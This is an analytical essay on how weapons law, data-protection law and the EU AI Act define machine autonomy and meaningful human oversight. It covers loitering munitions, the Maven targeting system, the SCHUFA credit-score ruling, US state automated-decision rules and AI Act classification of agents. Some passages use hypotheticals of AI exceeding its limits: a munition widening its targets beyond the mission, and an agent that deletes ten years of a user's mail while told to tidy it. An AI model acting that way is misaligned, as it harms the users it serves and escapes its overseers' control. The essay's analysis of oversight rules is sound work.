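| US directive (2023) | Yes, though it could avoid senior review if the military intended it only for radars that an operator had selected |
| UN rolling text (2025) | Yes, because setting the radar signals in advance does not exclude it |
| Red Cross | Yes |
| UK (2017) | No, because it follows rules and does not understand intent |
| France (2016) | No, because France considered such weapons purely a future possibility |
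| China (2018) | No, because it looks for radars specifically and does not learn |

Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that kill regardless of their target. A ban on weapons with all five features in China's definition would therefore prohibit almost nothing new, and a government could support it without giving up any weapon it was likely to build. Taddeo and Blanchard also note that China's army used a much broader definition in 2011, covering weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. They quote the UN's disarmament research institute, which warned that both supporters and opponents of these weapons will seek definitions that serve their own interests.

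A better argument for a narrow definition is that a weapon that rewrites its own mission and cannot be recalled is far more dangerous than a Harpy, so a law that treats them alike may be too strict for the Harpy or too lenient for the other weapon. Supporters of a broad definition answer that the narrow ones exclude the weapons that armies actually use. The Red Cross definition covers those weapons, but it also covers the Phalanx, so few navies would accept a complete ban based on it. It works better with rules that prohibit some weapons and limit the use of others.

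This may explain why the United States can accept a broad definition in its own directive, where the main consequence of meeting the definition is an internal review, with exemptions and a waiver. The same definition in a treaty with an absolute prohibition would restrict the United States far more.

Even with a shared definition of autonomy, people could still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that nobody has fielded complete autonomy of this kind, though Russia has come closest. An outsider watching the drone strike a lorry could not easily tell whether the drone or a remote pilot had chosen the target.

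### Limits that stand in for a person at the moment of attack

The rolling text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons and lists measures to achieve it, but does not require a person to approve each attack. The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", which many other states prefer.

States should limit the weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make autonomously. They should ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. States could also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

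Suppose a commander sends eight loitering munitions to attack air-defence radars in a valley, after checking that no radar stands near a village. The commander's judgement is sound at launch but gradually goes out of date. A lorry-mounted radar travelling at 50 km/h can move about 8 km in ten minutes and 33 km in forty. A shorter mission gives it less time to reach a village, and a smaller search area makes it more likely that the munitions will not attack it once it has moved. If each munition can attack only once, even a complete failure of target recognition causes at most eight wrong strikes.

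These limits resemble the operating limits of a driverless car, and civilian AI agents could have similar ones. They make it more likely that the situation at the moment of attack is still as the commander assessed it. They work less well where civilians and soldiers share streets, because the situation may change within seconds.

The ban on significant self-modification is harder to apply. A munition that takes a different route around a hill has probably not changed its mission significantly, but one that adds a new class of vehicle to its list of targets has. Broad instructions, such as "suppress the enemy's air defences", make the judgement more difficult, because an AI system could switch from attacking radars to attacking the power station that supplies them without changing the instruction. The ban protects people best if the commander states the mission narrowly enough for a change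 to be visible.

The draft joins its deactivation options with "and/or", so a munition that destroys itself after an hour may comply even if nobody can recall it during that hour. This suits weapons that must work while the enemy is jamming their radio links, but it means that an operator who notices civilians in the target area may be unable to stop the attack.

The draft's measures have less force than its prohibitions. The draft forbids the use of autonomous weapons whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, but it introduces the list of measures with "should". If the draft became a treaty unchanged, a state that exceeded a sensible time limit might not breach the treaty for that reason alone.

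### The Review Conference of November 2026

The legal status of the draft is undecided. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The 128 states parties decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

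The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

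Both reactions are understandable. The group now has a mandate to write an instrument, which it lacked during years of discussion, but the consensus rule lets any government block the result again in 2028. The description of an autonomous weapon is also not final, because the instrument's legal form is uncertain. A government may accept a broad definition in a voluntary framework but want a narrower one in a binding text.

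### Maven: software that proposes and a person who approves

The definitions in the table all exclude systems that suggest targets if a person must genuinely decide whether to attack each one. Such systems may already influence far more strikes than fully autonomous weapons. The best-known, the Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff find and process targets. According to CSIS, the Pentagon made it a programme of record in March 2026.

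*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

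Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab strike (*Outlook India*, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*The Next Web*, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

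If a human made the final decision, Maven was not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It might have been part of a semi-autonomous weapon, a category that includes systems that suggest targets to operators. It would then have needed no senior review, but the directive's rules on testing, training and understandable controls would have applied. Or Maven may not have been a weapon system at all, in which case the directive did not apply.

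Anthropic's restrictions have a similar boundary. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026 after it refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A safeguard against fully autonomous weapons does not obviously cover a model that helps propose targets for human approval.

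A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one officer had approved them all, the approval could hardly have been more than nominal. If 50 officers had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have chosen and checked many of the targets long before the war. The total therefore raises a serious question about human involvement, but more information is needed to answer it. Time pressure is also only part of the problem, because an officer with an hour to spare will still miss a school if every source on the screen is out of date.

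In the draft rolling text, the request that states reduce automation bias applies only to autonomous weapons, which need no human approval at the moment of attack. The draft does not cover software that makes suggestions for staff to approve, although staff who do this all day are more exposed to the bias.

CSIS wants to extend the American definition to software that directs weapons, since the decision to strike may be made in that software and not in the drone. The extended definition would cover such software if it began to order attacks by itself. It would not cover Maven as Amodei describes it, because it still applies only to systems that act without further human intervention. US senator Gallego (2026) raised the issue more directly in a letter asking the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. *Lawmaker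 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the question concerns AI-enabled decision support systems.

Critics of a wider definition can fairly point out that commanders have always relied on maps, lists and advice, and that humanitarian law already requires them to verify their targets. A rule that covered every tool used in targeting would also cover spreadsheets. The American test for medical software suggests a narrower approach, based on whether the person who approves a target can independently review the basis for it in the time available. An investigator could examine how long each approval took, how often officers rejected a proposal, and whether they consulted any information the software had not selected.

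## Decisions about individuals: how much human involvement counts

The laws on cars, medical software, trading and weapons each cover one kind of machine. Data protection law applies in any sector when an organisation uses personal data to make an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a loan or a job. The EU's rule applies only if the decision is fully automated, so a company can try to avoid it by adding a person. Newer laws in Britain, California and Colorado try to specify how much that person must contribute.

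### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

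An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

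Article 22 therefore applies when no human is involved in the decision, and one of the duties it imposes is to provide a human on request. It does not set out what the human must know or do in either case. Read literally, it would not apply if an employee clicked "confirm" on every refusal. EU data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines from 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidelines do not bind a court, and the EU Court of Justice later limited the loophole in a different way.

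### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

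The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the EU court set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score and it played a "determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision.

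This reasoning makes it much less important whether someone at the bank looked at the application. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, a bank employee's involvement could take the whole process outside Article 22. The Court wanted to prevent this circumvention. It was also concerned that OQ would be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

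The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the most likely exception, a German law that regulates the use of scores but not their production.

According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), the first condition was the difficult one because it was not obvious that a score could be a decision. Under the Court's solution, whether a score is a decision depends on how lenders use it. If one bank refuses every applicant with a low score and another refuses only half, the same score may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but only information when it sends it to the second. SCHUFA would need to know how its customers use its scores to know its own duties. The Court also did not specify how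 often a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly".

### Britain: "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The new provisions took full effect on 5 February 2026.

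The Act does not specify what a reviewer must know, read or be able to change. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, advises that review should be timely, competent, and meaningful rather than token.

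Meeting the definition now has milder consequences. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can usually let a machine decide if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. While the bill was in Parliament, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove the general right to meaningful human involvement in all other significant decisions.

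The same section has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision seems to avoid that description if an official could have intervened, even if the official never looked at the case. Under the general test, that unused opportunity would not count as human involvement.

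### California: "substantially replace"

California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, describe the reviewer in more detail. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition, which covers technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. A business does this if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

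- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three requirements are necessary. An experienced manager who may overrule the software but reads only its output fails the second. A junior employee who studies every file but has to follow the software fails the third. Together, the requirements come close to defining effective intervention, but they leave out time.

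Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business covered by the rules must give people notice before using the technology and, on request, information about how it produced their result. The business must also let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Tools used solely to assess ability in hiring or admissions are exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirement if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

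### Colorado: "materially influence"

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never implemented it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law's replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, if the output "materially influence[s]" an important decision in areas such as employment, housing and lending. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, unlike California, has no general exclusion for decisions that a human reviews, although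 a company might be able to show that its reviewers judged independently and the output did not materially influence the decision.

How a company could show this may depend on the state's attorney general, who is allowed, but not required, to issue rules clarifying "materially influence". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August. Under the first, almost any factor with more than a trifling effect would count. Under the second, an output might not count if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The two standards could give different results if, for example, a company averages one machine score with four interviewers' scores. The machine's score makes up a fifth of the total, which is more than trifling, but the interviewers' scores together clearly matter more.

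Both standards presume material influence if a decision-maker sees a ranking or recommendation about a person and the outcome is consistent with it. Under the second, a company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, reached a result consistent with that information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the October draft adopted the second standard and kept the presumption.

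Colorado treats "meaningful human review" differently, as something the company must provide to a person after an adverse outcome, to the extent "commercially reasonable". The review does not by itself take the original decision outside the law. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors.

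### Three hundred rankings in an hour

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for call-centre jobs. Its software ranks the applicants and recommends interviewing the top 30. For each applicant, a recruiter sees the rank and a two-line summary, with a link to the CV. She approves all 300 recommendations in an hour, spending twelve seconds on each, without opening a CV. She has been trained on the software and may overrule it.

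| Test | Does it cover the 270 rejections? | What the company must do if it does |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Not on a literal reading of "solely", but probably yes after SCHUFA | Stop, unless it can rely on an exception |
| UK general test | Probably yes, because her involvement is hardly meaningful | Inform applicants, hear them, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result |
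| UK intelligence services test, if one of them were the employer | No, because she had an opportunity to reject each recommendation | Nothing under this test |
| California | Yes, because she analysed nothing beyond the output | Give notice and information, but perhaps no opt-out or appeal, because of the hiring exception |
| Colorado (October draft) | Yes, because she saw the rankings, followed them and reviewed little else | Give notice beforehand, explain each rejection within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable |

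The GDPR result is the least certain. In SCHUFA, a separate company produced the score, whereas this employer may run the software itself and be able to explain it. The Court's concern about a gap in responsibility therefore applies less strongly here. But the Court's broad definition of a decision does not depend on who owns the software, and the recruiter followed the ranking every time.

Twelve seconds is sometimes enough. If the job required a lorry licence and the screen showed whether each applicant had one, the recruiter could check that requirement herself in that time. None of these laws sets a minimum time per case. Whether she opened the files and how often she disagreed with the software would be better evidence of her involvement, and the company's logs could show both.

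If she instead spends the whole hour reading the top 30 CVs, she never looks at the other 270. She has now reviewed some applications properly, but not those of the people she rejected unread, and each of them has received a separate decision. The Colorado drafts address this by extending the presumption to outputs that screen what a decision-maker sees. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, asked the state to accept that automatically sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is reasonable if a person then reads every case, but not if the sorting determines which cases go unread.

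### The reward for adding a reviewer

An hour of the recruiter's time costs the employer little. If that hour were enough to avoid Article 22, the employer could keep the same software and reject the same people. The applicants would be worse off than under a fully automated system, because they would lose the right to human intervention on the ground that a human had already been involved. A test of "solely" is circular in the same way as definitions that measure a machine's autonomy by the oversight it receives.

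Britain and California respond by requiring more of the reviewer. Companies still benefit from adding a person, but only if that person does some work. California's rule is easier to check because an investigator can examine the reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority separately. But under either rule, a company can design a process that looks adequate on paper, and experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that competent reviewers will stay independent.

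The test in SCHUFA and Colorado is instead how much the output affects the result, much as ESMA's test is who determined the terms of a trade, so having a recruiter merely confirm the ranking does not help the company. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example in which an employer's software recommends against promoting a developer. Two people review the recommendation, but the employer still has to explain the system's role to the developer.

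Crenshaw objects that Colorado's presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool still triggers the presumption, so companies have less reason to pay for human review. Crenshaw also argues that the presumption departs from the statute, which requires the tool's output to affect the outcome.

He is right that agreement in a single case proves little. Suppose a recruiter working without the rankings would agree with the software on 99% of applications, with the disagreements spread at random. If she sees the rankings and agrees with the software on one applicant, that is almost no evidence that she deferred to it. But using only her own judgment, she would agree on all 300 only about 5% of the time, so a perfect record is a reason to look more closely. The presumption would be fairer if it gave more weight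 to the pattern across many decisions than to agreement in one.

The burden on a careful company is also limited. It can rebut the presumption by keeping records of what its reviewers read. If it cannot rebut the presumption, it owes notices, explanations and a review on request, whereas the GDPR might prohibit the decision altogether. These lighter duties make a broad trigger easier to justify.

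Those duties can still be substantial when there are many applicants. If all 270 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the company would need 45 hours of staff time. It might argue that this is not commercially reasonable for a call-centre vacancy. If it did offer the reviews, it could not have the same recruiter spend twelve seconds on each, because she would again be defaulting to the system's output.

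## The EU AI Act: every system has some autonomy, and purpose triggers oversight

Under the EU AI Act, software that ranks job applicants needs human oversight because its provider offers it for that purpose. How closely a recruiter checks the rankings makes almost no difference to whether this duty applies, though it can determine whether EU data protection law treats a rejection as automated. The Act mentions autonomy when it defines an AI system and when it sets out how much oversight a system needs, but autonomy does not trigger the duty.

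### What "varying levels of autonomy" covers

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system "may" adapt after deployment, so it does not have to learn while in use.

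Under Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission (2025) relied on this recital in the February 2025 text of its guidelines on the definition, which it formally adopted in July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines exclude systems that require full manual control, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

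This threshold is very low. A spam filter meets it, and so does an agent that books a business trip from start to finish. The phrase "varying levels" allows for the agent being more autonomous than the filter, but that difference doesn't affect whether either system meets the definition.

The word "infers" narrows the definition more. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. Power Peg, the old function behind Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012, traded without anyone directing it, but it would probably not count as an AI system because it followed fixed rules. A chatbot would count, even if it does nothing until someone types a question.

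The definition of an AI system determines whether any part of the Act applies, including its ban on harmful manipulation. If the definition required a high level of autonomy, a company could try to escape the whole Act by adding a confirmation button. The low threshold makes this harder, but it also means the Act needs another way to decide which systems require human oversight.

### From intended purpose to high risk

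The Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, and classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Under the first route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Under the preamble, systems intended solely for automation or convenience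 do not perform a safety function. They can still qualify as safety components if their failure would endanger someone.

The second route covers specific uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services and benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

The list is exhaustive. It includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not managing a company's bank account, even if an agent manages the account for weeks without consulting anyone.

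These routes lead to very different results for the machines that other laws regulate as autonomous.

| System | Position under the AI Act | Does Article 14 on human oversight apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Annex III, employment | Yes |
| Diagnostic software that an independent body must assess | Annex I, Section A | Yes, unless later rules limit it because medical device law gives equivalent protection |
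| Self-driving car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly, because EU vehicle law is meant to incorporate similar requirements |
| Trading algorithm | On neither list | No |
| Weapon made exclusively for military use | Outside the Act | No |

The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery, such as factory robots, from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers will therefore still have to provide for human oversight, but under the machinery rules rather than the AI Act.

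### What the supervisor must be able to do

Article 14 places the first part of the oversight duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), the people assigned to this task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies;
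2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The list does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a police database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

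Article 26 places the second part on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

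Article 14 requires information and controls, and Article 26 requires competence and authority. Together they cover most of what effective intervention requires, but neither mentions time. One can argue that a supervisor with twelve seconds per case cannot "properly understand" or "correctly interpret" anything, or that "necessary support" includes a manageable workload. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so an employer could answer that staffing is its own decision.

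Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Suppose one hiring system ranks applicants for a recruiter, while another rejects the lowest-ranked applicants and emails them by itself. Both are high-risk because of their purpose. The second would need stronger measures, perhaps a delay before the emails go out or a daily limit on rejections, because a recruiter who only looks at the results would be too late to stop a rejection.

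Article 14 gives no scale for measuring autonomy and no method for weighing it against risk and context of use. A system that filters thousands of applicants but leaves the final choice to a person may be less autonomous than one that schedules a single interview unaided, yet pose a greater risk. This vagueness does less harm than it would if autonomy determined whether oversight was required at all. If a provider and a regulator disagree about a system's autonomy, the dispute is over how much oversight it needs, and the provider must supply some either way.

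### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, with consultation open until 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In early December, the guidelines still appear to be a draft. Even the final version will not bind the EU Court of Justice.

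In the draft, the European Commission takes the position that a person's involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. High-risk systems must have human oversight, but adding it does not keep a system from being classified as high-risk, so companies do not have the incentive to add a reviewer that Article 22 of the GDPR gives them.

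Human involvement can matter later, when a provider assesses whether a system is exempt from Annex III. Article 6(3) allows the exemption if the system does not pose a significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies, and the draft's examples indicate that the Commission reads these conditions narrowly.

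| Condition for exemption | May qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
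| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

In each successful example, a person does the substantive work. A provider can cite that person's role as evidence that the software performs only a minor task, but adding a reviewer does not help if the software performs a major one. For software that detects patterns in past decisions, the draft also requires any later review to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and to consider both the software's output and what the first assessor considered.

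The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. A program that ranks job applicants by their suitability for call-centre work profiles them, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter spends an hour on each application.

A drawback of the rule is that it requires a system to have the same documentation, testing and oversight features whether an employer reviews every case carefully or accepts every ranking, even though the careful employer's applicants face less danger. A defender of the rule could reply that the provider must build the system before it knows which employers will be careful. A careful employer can also use its existing reviewers to meet part of its duty under Article 26.

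Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must record their reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### Systems sold for almost any use

A test based on intended purpose works best when a product has an obvious purpose. An AI agent that can read files, send messages and operate a browser may have no purpose beyond doing what its user asks.

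In the general part of its draft, the European Commission responds by inferring a system's intended purpose from how the provider presents it. If the instructions, terms, advertising or technical documents present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the provider's material promotes them.

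DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption and warns that it may set a high bar. It notes that many providers explicitly advertise general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

The Commission's reading is hard to fault where the advertising mentions recruitment, because the definition of intended purpose expressly includes sales material. The case is weaker where a provider has advertised an assistant for "everyday office work" and never mentioned hiring. The definition, in Article 3(12), covers the use the provider intends and specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. The draft treats silence and foreseeability as evidence of intention, which brings it closer to a test of what the system can do. A court might decide that this goes further than the Act allows.

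Suppose two companies sell agents with the same model and tools. One promises to "automate any task at work". The other offers its agent for travel, calendars and expenses, and excludes every Annex III use in all its materials. Under the draft, the first agent is high-risk and the second is not, although both could rank job applicants equally well.

The first company would have to explain to supervisors how to oversee its agent when the agent marks exams, assesses benefit claims or scores borrowers. Most companies would probably rather exclude these uses, and would have to do so thoroughly. That would at least warn customers clearly. A provider that keeps a hiring example on its website would lose the protection of the exclusion.

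A customer who ignores the exclusion may take on the provider's obligations, because Article 25 imposes them on anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a five-person firm asks the second agent to rank applicants, it might have to ensure that the agent meets Article 14's design requirements, even though it cannot redesign the agent. It is debatable whether typing a request "modifies" a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

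### Several agents assessed as one

A company could also try to avoid high-risk status by dividing the work among several agents. In a hiring service, for example, one agent might collect CVs, a second extract qualifications into a table, a third compare the table with the job description, and a fourth draft the rejections. The provider might argue that the first two perform narrow procedural tasks and the fourth only writes up a result.

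The draft rejects this approach. The European Commission would assess several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft expressly includes "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. None of the four agents could then use the exemption, even one that would have qualified alone.

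A part can remain exempt if it is separable and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence the case. Converting scanned CVs to text is a typical narrow procedural task, but if the tool misreads "2 years" as "20 years", its output affects the ranking. Taken literally, the draft could therefore extend high-risk status to almost every component that handles the data. The Commission may intend to deny the exemption only to components that exercise some judgement, and the final version could clarify this.

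Timing is a further problem because a provider must classify a system before putting it on the market or into service. That is feasible when the provider has connected the four agents itself. But some agents can find and call on other agents while they work, so the combination that influences a decision may not exist yet. The provider would have to consider which combinations its agent could form and which of them it promotes in its own materials. If a customer's agent put together a hiring process that nobody had offered or requested, it would be difficult to identify any provider that intended it.

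In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission acknowledges that the Act has no separate category for agents but considers its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "sufficient to cover" them. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary, and some scholars dispute whether the Act's rules are adequate for agents. The Commission's statement is only about whether the definitions cover agents. An agent that meets the definition of an AI system needs a human supervisor under Article 14 only if it is high-risk.

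The Digital Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act in a new Annex XIV, which only lists codes for the kinds of technology that independent assessment bodies are qualified to examine. The list helps authorities find an assessor with suitable expertise and doesn't make any agent high-risk.

### A separate route for general-purpose models

The Act also regulates the general-purpose AI models inside many agents. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different systems. The Act imposes its strictest model-level duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model's autonomy can help trigger those duties.

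Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model individually after an overall assessment. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. The Commission also considers the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

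The Commission could therefore still designate a model trained with less computation than the presumption requires, because the model can work through long tasks alone and use a browser, a terminal and a payment system. The Commission considers autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in this assessment. Neither leads automatically to designation, because the Commission must weigh all the criteria. The provider of a designated model can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

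The resulting duties concern the model's risks across all its uses. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. Providers can demonstrate compliance using a voluntary Code of Practice, which covers autonomous capabilities and use in agents.

The Code also uses the word "oversight", but in a different sense. Its Commitment 8, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires providers to allocate four responsibilities within their own management: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board committee that reviews the company's safety work every quarter may perform "risk oversight" well without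 seeing what an agent does for a customer.

Suppose an agent built on a designated model misunderstands a request to tidy a mailbox and deletes ten years of correspondence. The model's provider should have tested whether the model tends to take drastic actions, and may have to correct the model if the fault creates a systemic risk. But the designation does not require anyone to watch the agent, approve the deletion or be able to stop it. That duty would come from Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, and tidying a mailbox is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

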